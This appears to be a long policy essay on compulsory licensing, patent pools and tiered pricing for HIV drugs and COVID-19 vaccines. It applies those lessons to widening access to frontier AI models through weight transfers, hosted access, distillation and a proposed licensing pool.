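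In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination of three AIDS drugs for $350 per patient per year, compared with an original price of at least $10,000. The patent holders had begun to offer discounts in 2000, but the lowest price they had announced for the same combination was about $1,000. To get these discounts, countries had to be on a restricted list and negotiate one by one, whereas Cipla published its price and offered it to everyone.

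Prices kept falling as other manufacturers entered the market. Weber and Mills cite an estimate by the legal scholar Heinz Klug that a drug's price falls by 70% to 90% only once three or more generic companies compete. The standard treatment today, which includes the newer drug dolutegravir, costs less than $45 a year in low- and middle-income countries. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *2025 HIV Market Report* (2025), more than 25 million adults were on treatment in 2024 in countries that can buy generics, and 97% of them took a combination based on dolutegravir. Their drugs cost about $1.1 billion a year at $45 per person, compared with the $25 billion they would cost at $1,000 per person.

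The lack of patents also led to a better product. In rich countries, three different companies held the patents on stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, so anyone who wanted to combine the drugs in one pill had to negotiate with all three. Indian firms made the pill without having to negotiate. It was easier to take and to ship, and it became the mainstay of many treatment programmes. In rich countries, the first three-in-one AIDS pill to combine drugs from different patent holders came out only in 2006.

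Patent law only partly explains the price, because donors paid for most of the pills and their large orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand. But the donors switched to generics once they could. Generics rose from 15% of the AIDS drugs bought by PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, in 2005 to 89% in 2008. 't Hoen and colleagues report an estimated saving of $323 million over those four years.

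This source of supply narrowed when India's extra time to comply with TRIPS ran out in 2005. Indian manufacturers could still copy the older AIDS drugs, but they might now need permission from the patent holder or a government to copy newer ones.

### The export rule and its single use

WTO members agreed on a solution to the export problem in August 2003, and it became Article 31*bis* of TRIPS in 2017. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and roughly how much. Unless it is one of the least-developed countries, it must also show that it can't make enough itself. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to produce only that amount, all of which must go to the importing country. The manufacturer gives the product special labels or markings so that customs officers can spot pills diverted to richer markets. It also posts the quantities on a website before shipping.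 The patent holder gets one payment, in the exporting country.

Canada passed a law to implement the rule, adding a two-year limit on each licence and a list of eligible drugs. The law also tied the royalty to the importing country's level of development, a feature campaigners liked.

The Canadian generic company Apotex agreed in December 2004 to produce a three-in-one AIDS pill for export. The pill wasn't on Canada's list, and the cabinet took until September 2005 to add it. The Canadian regulator approved the product in mid-2006, but no country asked for it for the next year. In July 2007, Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 15.6 million tablets. Apotex couldn't agree terms with the patent holders, and it received a compulsory licence on 19 September. Rwanda still had to put the contract out to tender, which Apotex could have lost. Apotex won, and shipped a total of 14.4 million tablets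 in September 2008 and September 2009. It estimated that the full authorised quantity would treat about 21,000 people for a year.

No country has used the rule since, and those involved disagree about why. In a 2010 statement to the WTO, published by Knowledge Ecology International, Canada argued that the system worked well. It said that licensing took just over two months of the three and a half years Apotex needed, and that most of the early delay arose because no country had come forward. Weber and Mills think countries stayed away because of the system itself. A government that wants the drugs has to say so publicly, which exposes it to pressure from drug companies and their home governments. When the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières approached several governments, they said they didn't want to identify themselves. The manufacturer also has little reason to persist. Apotex charged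 only for the ingredients. It is privately owned, and a company with outside shareholders would find that price hard to justify.

Canada's figure of two months is right for the licence, but it leaves out the wait for a place on the list. The low number of requests is also weak evidence of low need if making a request is risky. But Canada was right that countries had easier options, since many could still buy Indian copies of older drugs without using the export rule.

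*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2026) reports five attempts to use the rule up to 2024, of which only Rwanda's succeeded. In 2021 Bolivia wanted a COVID-19 vaccine made in Canada, but the vaccine wasn't on Canada's list. The paper counts the Canadian and Bolivian halves of that request as two of the five attempts.

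### Licences in Brazil, India and Colombia

Compulsory licences for a country's own use have a much better record. Brazil began granting patents on medicines in 1996, nine years before TRIPS required it to, while promising free AIDS treatment. At one point, three patented drugs out of 17 took up 75% of the programme's drug budget. In May 2007, after talks with the drug company Merck failed, Brazil issued a licence for efavirenz. It had been paying $1.59 a pill and could import an Indian version for about $0.45. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the saving at about $30 million a year. Brazil also wanted to make the drug itself, but its state laboratory didn't deliver any until 2009, because a manufacturer that knows what is in a pill still has to work out how to make it reliably in bulk.

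India issued its first compulsory licence in March 2012, for Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. The Indian company Natco had applied on the grounds that Bayer supplied only a small fraction of eligible patients, charged more than patients could afford, and didn't make the drug in India. Bayer's price was about 280,000 rupees a month, then about $5,500. Natco had to charge no more than 8,800 rupees a month, about $175, and pay Bayer a 6% royalty, later raised to 7%. India has hardly used compulsory licences since, even though its factories had supplied the world with AIDS drugs.

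In April 2024, Colombia issued a compulsory licence for dolutegravir, an HIV drug owned by ViiV Healthcare. ViiV had licensed generic companies to supply poorer countries but left out Colombia, which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income. It set prices there partly by the government's ability to pay. Colombia was paying about $1,224 per patient per year in 2023, while a regional purchasing fund could buy the generic for $44, according to EATG's *Colombia issues compulsory license to enable it to access generic HIV drug*. ViiV Healthcare (2024) said it was disappointed and that it had put forward proposals it thought would meet the government's aims.

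The first generic shipment arrived by February 2025. Kanaga Raja, citing campaigners' published figures, reports that the price of a month's supply fell from almost $100 to $3. Colombia One's *Colombia Wins International Litigation to Produce Generics of a Drug* gives higher prices, over $200 and around $6, but both sets of figures show a fall of about 97%. The court of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, later upheld the licence. Colombia got the pills within ten months because generic manufacturers were already making them for other countries.

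### Licences issued and licences threatened

Successes like these don't show how often the power works, so Dunn and colleagues tried to count every attempt. They searched medical and legal databases, checked each report against other sources, and combined the results with an existing database. An "instance" in their count is an announcement that a government plans to license a drug, a formal request that it do so, or the licence itself. They found 149 between 2001 and 2024:

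| Outcome | Instances |
|---|---|
| Government issued the licence | 91 |
| No licence, but the patent holder cut its price | 14 |
| No licence, but the patent holder granted a voluntary one | 8 |
| No licence, but the patent holder donated the drug | 1 |
| No licence, for other reasons | 26 |
| Still pending | 9 |

About three quarters of the attempts therefore ended in either a licence or a concession. Patients may not have got the drug each time, because Dunn and colleagues count a licence as issued even if the government never bought anything under it. Some companies might have cut their prices anyway. But a minister who mentions a licence in a private meeting leaves no record, so the count probably misses many successful threats.

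Attempts to obtain compulsory licences now succeed less often. Governments issued about 70% of the licences considered up to 2016, most of them for AIDS drugs, but only a third of those considered since, although a quarter of the later cases are still open. Rich countries accounted for 54% of cases in the last decade, up from 15% in the one before, as patients there began to ask for cancer drugs and treatments for rare diseases that their own health systems found too expensive. Success also depends a lot on who asks. Only three of the 32 attempts by campaigners and patient groups produced a licence. Companies have more reason to take threats from governments seriously, because governments buy the drugs and sign the licences.

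### COVID-19 vaccines and the problem of know-how

Companies that wanted to copy AIDS drugs usually lacked only legal permission, because many chemists could work out how to make a small molecule. Vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to produce a protein that trains the immune system, were much harder to copy. The manufacturer has to wrap the fragile mRNA in tiny particles of fat, and small changes in the process can alter the product. A company can usually win approval for a copy of a simple pill by showing that the body absorbs it like the original, but a copy of an mRNA vaccine needs its own clinical trials.

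In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend patents, trade secrets and several other rights on all COVID-19 products. Rich countries with large drug industries resisted. A year after the first vaccines came into use, health workers had given 9 billion doses, only about 1% of them in low-income countries. In June 2022 WTO members agreed to a much narrower measure, which allowed developing countries to authorise the production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holders' consent for five years and to export as much as they wanted. The decision left out treatments and tests, and it gave no access to trade secrets. By then the world had more vaccine than it could use, and no country is known to have made any under the decision.

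The wider proposal might have helped more, but Moderna's conduct suggests that patents alone were holding back little production. In October 2020 the company promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no rival brought out a copy. This evidence is imperfect, because other companies held patents on parts of the technology and Moderna's promise was temporary. Still, when Moderna wanted more capacity, it shared its know-how with a contractor in Switzerland, and the new production lines were making vaccine within months.

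The World Health Organization tried to supply the know-how without the companies. In 2021 it set up an mRNA technology transfer programme around Afrigen, a small Cape Town company that would develop a process and teach it to manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help. Afrigen started from the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine and had made a version in the laboratory by early 2022. The programme later trained 15 partner manufacturers, from Brazil to Vietnam, but it had no approved vaccine by the end of 2025.

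This is partly because demand for COVID-19 vaccines had fallen by the time the partners were ready to make one. The programme did show that outsiders can rebuild a difficult technology from published information. But they took far longer than the originator's engineers would have, and in a pandemic such a delay means more deaths.

### What a licence for a frontier model would have to compel

Suppose Kenya's government wanted to give its schools and clinics a leading American model at cost, and the developer refused. Article 31 of TRIPS would be of little use. Developers hold some patents, and Kenya could override any that were valid there, but others still couldn't run the model because the developer keeps it secret. TRIPS requires members to protect trade secrets and has no procedure for compulsorily licensing them.

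Dunn and colleagues want national laws to let compulsory licences for medicines also give access to undisclosed information where the licensee needs it. Even with such a law, Kenya would struggle to enforce an order against an AI company whose computers and staff are in the United States. Only the American government could readily compel the company to share the information, and Article 73 of TRIPS lets any country withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

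If a government ordered a transfer, the order would have to cover several things. The weights are the simplest to hand over, because they are a file. A recipient with enough chips could run the model within days, rather than the years Afrigen spent. But the transfer could not be reversed, even if copies reached people who wanted to remove the safeguards. With drugs, by contrast, a government can end a licence when an emergency passes, and customs officers can look for diverted pills by their colour.

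The weights would also fall behind the frontier within a year or so. To build a successor, the recipient would need the training data and code, the records of failed experiments, and people who understand them. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily make engineers explain them well. The mRNA programme suggests that a capable outsider could eventually build a successor without the company's help, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

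Compute raises a different problem, because a licence doesn't create any. Many countries can use a patented idea at once, but computing time used by one country is unavailable to the others. To get more, a government could buy or rent chips, or conceivably seize them. TRIPS also restricts compulsory licences more tightly for semiconductor technology than for medicines, allowing them only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. Even with permission, few countries have a factory that could make advanced chips, and the export rule of Article 31*bis* covers only pharmaceutical products.

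A more practical order would leave the model on the developer's servers and require the developer to serve local users at a regulated price, as governments do with electricity companies. The developer could keep its secrets and still watch for misuse. But it could also withdraw from the country, and the service would stop the same day. By contrast, when Abbott responded to a Thai licence by refusing to launch several new drugs there, Thailand could still import generics of the drug it had licensed.

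### Open weights and distillation as AI's generics

Open-weight models are the obvious counterpart of generic drugs. Any cloud company can run one, so hosts compete on price much as Cipla and its rivals did, and users don't depend on a single supplier. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI concluded that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel added that results also depend on skills and institutions, and that data attracts the least investment even though it has the highest reuse value.

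The comparison between generics and open-weight models has limits. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, while the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. More importantly, Cipla made its pills against the patent holders' wishes, whereas an open-weight model is usually available because its developer chose to publish it. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence. That holds for models people have already downloaded, but they still depend on the developer's willingness to publish the next one.

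Open models could still give governments some of the bargaining power that Brazil and Colombia got from Indian drug factories. A threat to issue a compulsory licence is credible when another supplier is ready to provide the drug. A health ministry can't make that threat to a frontier AI developer, but it can threaten to run an open model instead. The better the open model is, the less the developer can charge, though this threat is weakest when only the newest model meets the ministry's needs.

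Distillation is closer to what Indian chemists did. A company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It needs only access to the finished product, not the weights or the developer's consent. However, a chemist who has worked out how to make a pill never needs the original again, while a company that distils has to query each new model it wants to copy, and the developer can cut off its access if it notices. The company also needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from.

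The practice has already caused a dispute between governments. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

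It is unclear how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American one supports tighter controls and the Chinese one gives more credit to Chinese engineers. If the official is right, copying spreads AI capabilities very effectively, and blocking it would leave the followers further behind. They would keep much of their progress without access to American models if distillation is only one factor among several.

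Distillation also threatens the originator's income more than generic AIDS drugs did. Cipla sold mostly in countries where the patent holders sold very little, and patents kept its pills out of the United States and Europe, where those companies made their money. A distilled model can compete with the original everywhere, including the markets that pay for the research. Developers who fear this have a reason to restrict who can use their best models and how much, and some of the people they shut out will be ordinary users in poorer countries.

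## Licensing by consent: voluntary licences and patent pools

A developer that objects to unauthorised copying can still allow some copying on its own terms. Drug companies do this through voluntary licences, contracts that let another manufacturer make and sell a patented medicine, usually in named countries. About 26 million people in 129 low- and middle-income countries now have access to an HIV treatment made under such contracts, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *From Innovation to Access*. Companies sign partly because a government might otherwise override the patent, and partly because they usually give up little income.

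### The terms of a licence

The territory is the list of countries where the licensee may sell. It is often the most disputed term, because patients outside it gain nothing.

The royalty that a licensee pays the patent holder is usually small. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that more than 60% of licences from the Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit intermediary, were royalty-free. About 30% required a royalty, typically 5% of net sales. On HIV treatment that costs $45 a year, a 5% royalty is $2.25.

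Quality rules require the licensee to get approval from a strict drug regulator or the World Health Organization's prequalification programme, which vets medicines for donors and UN agencies. Some licences also include technology transfer, in which the patent holder teaches the licensee how to make the product, though a maker of simple pills can often manage without it.

Finally, the licensee may not sell in countries where the patent holder wants to keep its own prices. Many of the Medicines Patent Pool's licences relax this ban by allowing sales outside the licensed territory where they would not infringe a patent.

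A licence can also divide the market inside a country. ViiV Healthcare's licence for cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV, originally left out private buyers in ten countries, including India, Egypt and Vietnam. ViiV added them in 2025, in return for a royalty.

The number of licensees also affects price. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines* points out that a company negotiating directly with a manufacturer may grant an exclusive licence, whereas the Medicines Patent Pool grants only non-exclusive ones. An exclusive licensee has no competitor to push its price down.

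### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposed a patent pool for HIV drugs in 2002. As 't Hoen and colleagues recount, he modelled it on the pool that the US government set up in 1917 so that manufacturers could build military aircraft without first settling every patent claim. The Medicines Patent Pool began work in 2010 with money from Unitaid, an international health funder. It later expanded to cover hepatitis C, tuberculosis and other diseases.

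The Medicines Patent Pool's staff draw up a list of priority drugs with the WHO and other experts. They then ask each patent holder for a licence that covers as many countries as possible and allows new combinations and children's versions. Once a company agrees, the pool invites generic manufacturers to apply for sublicences, checks that they can meet the quality rules, and signs up several of them on the same terms. By the end of 2025 it had licensed 44 products from 22 companies, with a staff of fewer than 50, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

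Economists would call most of this a clearinghouse rather than a patent pool. As Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) explain, a clearinghouse offers licences for separate products, or for products that can replace one another, while a pool bundles patents that a manufacturer needs together. Bundling can lower the royalty without costing the patent holders anything.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies each hold a patent that every maker of a vaccine needs. Manufacturers will buy licences for 12 million doses if there is no royalty, and for one million fewer with each dollar of total royalty per dose. If the companies set their royalties separately, each does best by charging $4 a dose. The total is then $8, manufacturers make 4 million doses, and each company earns $16 million. A pool could instead charge $4 for both patents together. Manufacturers would then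 make 8 million doses and pay $32 million, which still gives each company $16 million. The number of doses doubles because neither company, acting alone, took account of how its royalty reduced the other's sales.

Versaevel and colleagues model a pool under the same condition, that no patent holder may earn less inside it than outside. They find that the benefit to buyers grows more than proportionally as patents are divided among more owners. HIV drugs offered less of this benefit than one might expect. Galasso and Schankerman found that the pool increased licensing about as much for single drugs as for combinations, probably because many combinations contained only drugs from one company, or one patented drug and some older unpatented ones.

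### What the pool has changed

The Medicines Patent Pool estimates that medicines from its licensees averted 2.2 million deaths between 2010 and 2025, assuming that patients would otherwise have had no treatment or the next best one. It credits its own licences with averting 62,000 deaths, about 3% of that number. This second estimate comes from a model that compares each country with and without the pool's licences and allows for the possibility that buyers would have got the same drug anyway, often at a higher price. Using the same model, the pool estimates that its licences added 6.7 million years of treatment for individual patients, out of the 168 million that licensees supplied.

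The smaller figures are the right ones for judging the pool, but they depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, and the pool produced them itself. The Medicines Patent Pool (2021) projected that licences it had already signed would save 170,000 lives by 2030. The *MPP Roche Voluntary Licence Baloxavir Marboxil Licence Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the pool's licence for a flu drug, put the figure at 170,000 by 2035. The pool had signed more licences in the meantime, so either its expectations fell or its method became stricter.

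The financial case looks good on any of the published estimates. The pool estimates that it actually saved buyers $2.6 billion up to 2025. It also cites $12 billion in "theoretical expenditures avoided", the amount buyers would have had to spend to get the same quantity of these drugs without the licences. Most buyers would never have spent that money, so the $2.6 billion is the better measure of savings. In *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017) estimated that each dollar spent on the pool would save global health budgets $43 by 2028. They compared generic prices with the patent holders' discounted prices in countries that gained access through the pool. The ratio would be lower if those countries could have obtained generics in another way. Some of the researchers worked for the pool.

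An independent study, *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang 2019), tested the pool's effect using data from more than 100 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2017. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after a drug joined the pool for a given country with the change over the same period for drugs and countries outside it. Joining the pool raised the generic share of a drug's purchases in a country by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst's summary of the published study, and by more where the drug was under patent.

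Wang also looked for harm to research and found none. Companies outside the pool ran more trials with pooled drugs, while those inside moved towards new compounds. But the overall rise in research was weak, and companies may have pooled drugs that researchers were about to study anyway. A higher generic share doesn't show how many more people got treatment, because the same patients may have switched to a cheaper supplier.

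Galasso and Schankerman asked whether the licences led to drugs on sale. They followed 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. The pool might have chosen drugs that generic companies already wanted, so they also compared the pooled drugs with others that the pool had tried and failed to obtain. A second check used the World Bank's dividing line between lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, because patent holders often refuse to license above it. Both checks supported the main result, a very large increase in licensing. The effect on sales was much smaller:

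| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one generic company has a licence for a drug in a country | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licensee sells the drug there, if a licence exists | 62% | 12% |
| Resulting chance that a licensee sells the drug there | 7% | 10% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. A company that negotiates on its own asks for a licence only where it plans to sell, while one that signs with the pool receives rights in up to 131 countries, including many where it does not plan to sell. The published version, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (2024), also attributes the gap to this bundling.

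But the sales data covered only 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, so it missed the region where the pool's HIV drugs matter most. Large donor orders in Africa gave licensees a reason to sell there. Over half of the pool's drug and country pairs had also been added within the previous five years, and many licensees were still preparing to launch.

Without such orders, generic cancer drugs can take years to arrive and reach few patients. Novartis licensed its leukaemia drug nilotinib to the pool in 2022, and the first patients received the generic in 2025. Licensees supplied 1.2 million capsules that year, enough for about 800 patients.

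### Lenacapavir and the countries left out

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, is a hard test of voluntary licensing because it is new, highly effective and expensive. None of the 2,134 young women who received it in a trial in South Africa and Uganda became infected. The manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, set a US list price of $28,218 a year when American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025.

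In October 2024, Gilead licensed its HIV prevention drug lenacapavir directly to six generic manufacturers, without using the Medicines Patent Pool. The royalty-free licences allow sale in 120 mainly low-income and lower-middle-income countries. In September 2025, donors including the Gates Foundation and Unitaid announced agreements with two of the manufacturers to supply the drug from 2027 for about $40 per person a year, roughly 1/700 of the US price.

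To cover the wait, Gilead agreed to supply up to two million people over three years at no profit, through the Global Fund and the US government's AIDS programme. The first deliveries reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, five months after US approval. Gilead made these doses itself, so the speed of the first deliveries depended on the company and the donors rather than on generic competition.

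The licences leave out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, even though people in all four volunteered for one of the drug's main trials. These countries are richer than most of the 120, and Gilead can hope to earn money there. But a country's average income is a poor guide to whether people at risk of HIV can afford a drug, or whether their health service will buy it for them.

Galasso and Schankerman found that such lines sharply divide similar countries. Among countries within $500 of the World Bank's upper-middle-income threshold, which was about $4,000 of national income per person in 2018, those just below it were included in the pool's licences 56% of the time, compared with 18% for those just above. The two groups had similar populations, HIV rates and health spending.

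The pattern has continued with newer drugs. In July 2026 Merck licensed alimatravir, a monthly prevention pill still in its final trials, to seven manufacturers for 129 countries. In *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year*, the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable objects that Merck excluded many of the same countries as Gilead and ViiV, including some with high rates of new infection. An excluded government can still negotiate a discount or issue a compulsory licence, as Colombia did for dolutegravir.

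### The pool that vaccine makers avoided

In May 2020 the WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), through which companies could share patents, data and manufacturing knowledge. None of the main vaccine makers joined. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea nonsense and dangerous, and the industry argued that patents had made the rapid research possible.

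The companies also had commercial reasons to stay out of the pool. Rich countries were ordering every dose the companies could make, and Pfizer alone sold about $37 billion of vaccine in 2021. Sharing their mRNA methods would have taught rivals how to make future products as well as the current one. The governments that paid for research or ordered doses in advance had not required them to join.

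These reasons probably mattered more than any dislike of pools, because the same industry licensed COVID-19 pills. In late 2021, Merck and Pfizer licensed their antivirals to the Medicines Patent Pool, for 105 and 95 countries respectively. A chemist can copy a pill without learning the secrets behind a company's next product, and the companies kept the richer markets for themselves. The licences came too late for the worst of the pandemic, but the Medicines Patent Pool lists both drugs among the new products it helped to supply between 2023 and 2025.

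AstraZeneca shared its vaccine through contracts with manufacturers it chose. It signed a licence with the Serum Institute of India in June 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and helped the company start production. Indians began receiving the vaccine in January 2021, the same month it was first given outside trials in Britain, and the institute made over a billion doses that year. In March 2021, though, India held back most exports because of its own outbreak. Even a licence to supply 90 countries doesn't prevent the manufacturer's government from blocking exports.

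In August 2023, three months after the WHO declared the emergency over, C-TAP obtained licences for a vaccine from the Taiwanese company Medigen, an experimental Spanish vaccine and a Chilean antibody test. The WHO later replaced C-TAP with a broader scheme for health technologies, through which the Nigerian company Codix Bio is learning to make a rapid test. A South Korean firm developed the test for COVID-19, and it is now used for malaria and HIV. These products are useful, but C-TAP was meant for the vaccines that the world needed in 2021.

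### How long patients wait for generics

Negotiating the licence for dolutegravir took less than a year, while developing the generics, testing them and getting them approved took about three. American regulators approved the drug in August 2013, and ViiV licensed it to the Medicines Patent Pool in April 2014. The Indian company Cipla signed a sublicence that June. Cipla and another licensee, Mylan, did not apply for WHO prequalification until November 2016, and no generic shipments went to developing countries before the spring of 2017. Galasso and Schankerman describe the launch as one of the pool's faster ones.

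A licence can reduce supply at first. Galasso and Schankerman found that patent holders became less likely to sell a drug in a country soon after the drug joined the pool, before the generic companies were ready. For the first four years, the chance that anyone sold the drug there was about five percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. After that, they estimate, the quantity sold rose by about 61%. A contract could prevent the early drop by requiring the patent holder to keep selling until a licensee takes over.

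Signing licences earlier shortens the wait for generics. Gilead licensed lenacapavir eight months before American approval, and if the generics arrive in 2027 as planned, they will follow that approval by about two years. Merck's licensees for alimatravir can start work even before the trials end, though they risk spending money on a drug that fails.

People died because of the three-and-a-half-year wait for generic dolutegravir, but the drug kept its value and is still part of the standard HIV treatment. A frontier model loses its lead within months, so a licensee who waited that long would receive a model several generations old.

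How much a late licence matters depends on the task. A nurse who wants help reading a chest X-ray needs a model that reads it accurately, and a newer model's ability to prove theorems makes little difference. But a late licence may be worth almost nothing to a software company in Nairobi whose rival in San Francisco has a better model, or to a bank whose attackers use newer AI than its defenders.

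An AI licensee could also start much sooner than a drug manufacturer because it would have no factory to build. Most of the delay would come from negotiation, security checks and the developer's wish to protect its lead. The parties could shorten this delay by agreeing in advance that the licence will cover each model a fixed number of months after its release.

### The UN guidance on licensing health AI

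Three United Nations agencies have begun to apply some of these ideas to AI in medicine. *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026), joint guidance from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), advises innovators on patents, trade secrets, regulation and licensing, with examples from companies. The guidance is not binding (Health Policy Watch, *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*).

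Field-of-use licensing, the main tool for widening access, grants rights to the same technology separately by region, market or medical purpose. WIPO's chapter *Commercialization pathways* suggests that a company could keep rich markets for itself while licensing local partners in poorer ones. It could also offer different terms for different parts of a product. For example, a company might share its training methods and let a hospital adapt its algorithm to local diseases, but keep its patient data secret. The chapter mentions the Medicines Patent Pool as one possible channel for licences.

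They also recommend hosted access at lower prices for poorer health systems. Clinics then do not need to buy special hardware, but they depend on their internet connection and on the supplier's willingness to continue the service. The guidance therefore proposes commitments to keep the service running, store data locally and provide versions that work offline. Joyce Nabende, who heads the AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda, also asked for offline models when the agencies presented the guidance.

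The chapter's examples support splitting rights by disease more than splitting them by national income. BenevolentAI, a British company, gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights in certain disease areas and kept the rest of its platform for other partners. Both companies expected to profit, which is less likely when the partner is a health ministry with a small budget.

The example closest to the access problem is Qure.ai, an Indian company whose software looks for tuberculosis and other conditions in medical scans. It serves about 15 million patients a year, and its tools are used in over 90 countries. WIPO attributes its position mainly to regulatory approvals, its own image collections and its development methods, rather than to patents. A rival that licensed only Qure.ai's patents would therefore gain little. A useful licence for medical AI has to include the model, its updates and enough evidence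 for a regulator to approve it.

### A pool for frontier models

A pool for frontier AI could hold at least four things. Developers could contribute the weights of older models, which approved cloud companies would run in named countries. They could also contribute hosted access to their newest models, and the pool would distribute this access to schools, clinics or small firms. They could permit distillation for named purposes, so that a health ministry could lawfully train a small offline model on a frontier model's answers. Many organisations could contribute supporting material, such as safety filters, tests and recordings in under-served languages.

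The savings from bundling would come mainly from the supporting material. A developer of a medical assistant in Hausa might need speech recordings from one owner, medical texts from another and a testing method from a third, and each could ask too much. Frontier models are mostly substitutes, so a collection of them would be a clearinghouse. It would be useful with only one or two members, whereas a vaccine pool that lacks one essential patent may be unable to license anything. Wang found that the Medicines Patent Pool was already changing what countries bought by 2017, when only four of the nine companies with branded HIV drugs had joined.

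The terms of a medicine licence carry over unevenly:

| Term | Pool licence for an HIV pill | Possible licence for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Named countries, often chosen by income | Named countries, with users checked by location or institution |
| Royalty | None, or about 5% of sales | None, or a small share of what the host charges |
| Quality rules | Approval by a strict regulator or the WHO | Security checks on the host, and tests in local languages |
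| Technology transfer | Often unnecessary for simple pills | Help with running and adapting the model |
| Ban on sale elsewhere | Contracts, packaging and customs checks | Contracts and access controls, but no remedy once weights leak |

A developer might join a pool for much the same reasons as a drug company. Galasso and Schankerman argue that in a small, poor market, the cost of negotiating and policing a licence can exceed the income from it. A pool takes over most of that cost, and the company gets credit for helping. *Voluntary Licensing* (2024), the Medicines Patent Pool's study with the Boston Consulting Group, also counts avoided costs among the benefits to companies. A developer could also win users who would otherwise build their services on a free open-weight model, and it might hope to discourage stricter laws.

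Goodwill alone has been a weaker motive than these lists suggest. In a 2022 presentation, Galasso and Schankerman reported that the hope of royalties explained where drug companies licensed directly, outside the pool, better than the wish to look responsible did. Companies licensed more readily in richer developing countries. If an AI pool relied on developers' generosity, developers would therefore probably be most willing to license in the countries that need the pool least.

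The fear of leaks would be a larger obstacle than for medicines, because anyone can copy leaked weights without limit. Suppose a developer expects to gain $20 million from joining and would lose $10 billion if its newest weights leaked. It should refuse to hand them over unless the extra risk of a leak is below 0.2%. These figures are invented, but a modest gain against a very large possible loss is realistic. The calculation also leaves out the harm that criminals could do with the model.

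Developers would therefore probably offer only hosted access to their newest models, and release weights to the pool only for models they had already replaced. But a pooled model is worth having only until an open-weight model matches it, so if a developer waited a year to contribute its weights, people might already be able to download a better model. Hosted access to the newest models avoids this problem, but the developer could still end that access.

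Neither kind of licence would remove the running costs. Competition between approved hosts could bring prices close to the cost of chips, electricity and staff, but a school that couldn't afford even that would need someone else to pay the difference.

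## Charging poorer users less

A company can also keep production to itself and lower its price in poor countries. This is a form of tiered pricing, which means charging poorer buyers less than richer ones for the same product. Streaming services and software firms already do this because it raises their profits, so it doesn't require a donor or a court order. But the most profitable price in a poor country may still be more than most people there can pay.

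### The price a seller would choose

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a drug costs $50 per patient to make. In a rich country, 500,000 patients would buy it at $550, and each extra dollar would deter 1,000 buyers. In a poor country, 500,000 would buy it at $100, and each extra dollar would deter 10,000, so nobody would pay $150.

The company earns the most by charging $550 in the rich country and $100 in the poor one. It earns $250 million in the rich country and $25 million in the poor one, before research costs. If it had to charge the same price everywhere, it would stay at $550 and sell nothing in the poor country, because any price low enough to find buyers there would earn it less than half as much. With separate prices, half a million more patients get the drug, the company earns $25 million more, and patients in the rich country still pay $550.

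The general rule is (P − MC) / P = 1 / E, where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost, and E is the percentage of sales the seller loses by raising the price 1%. In the rich country E is 1.1, so the mark-up over cost is 91% of the price. In the poor country E is 2, so the mark-up is 50% of the price.

Danzon and Towse (2003), in *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals*, defend tiered pricing using Ramsey prices, which are the prices that do the most good while still covering research costs. A profit-seeking company would choose mark-ups in the same proportions to one another, though they may all be higher. Danzon and Towse therefore expect companies to set roughly the right relative prices without a regulator, while competition from rival drugs keeps prices down overall. They cite a simulation in which separate national prices gave about four to seven times as many people access as a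 single world price.

But charging separate prices can also raise what buyers in richer countries pay. If two countries are closer in income, a company that had to charge both the same price might set it somewhere between the two separate prices, which would be lower than what the richer country would otherwise pay. In the example, the poor country's price of $100 is also still twice what the drug costs to make. Competition among generic manufacturers would bring the price close to $50, and at $50 a million patients there would buy the drug instead of half a million.

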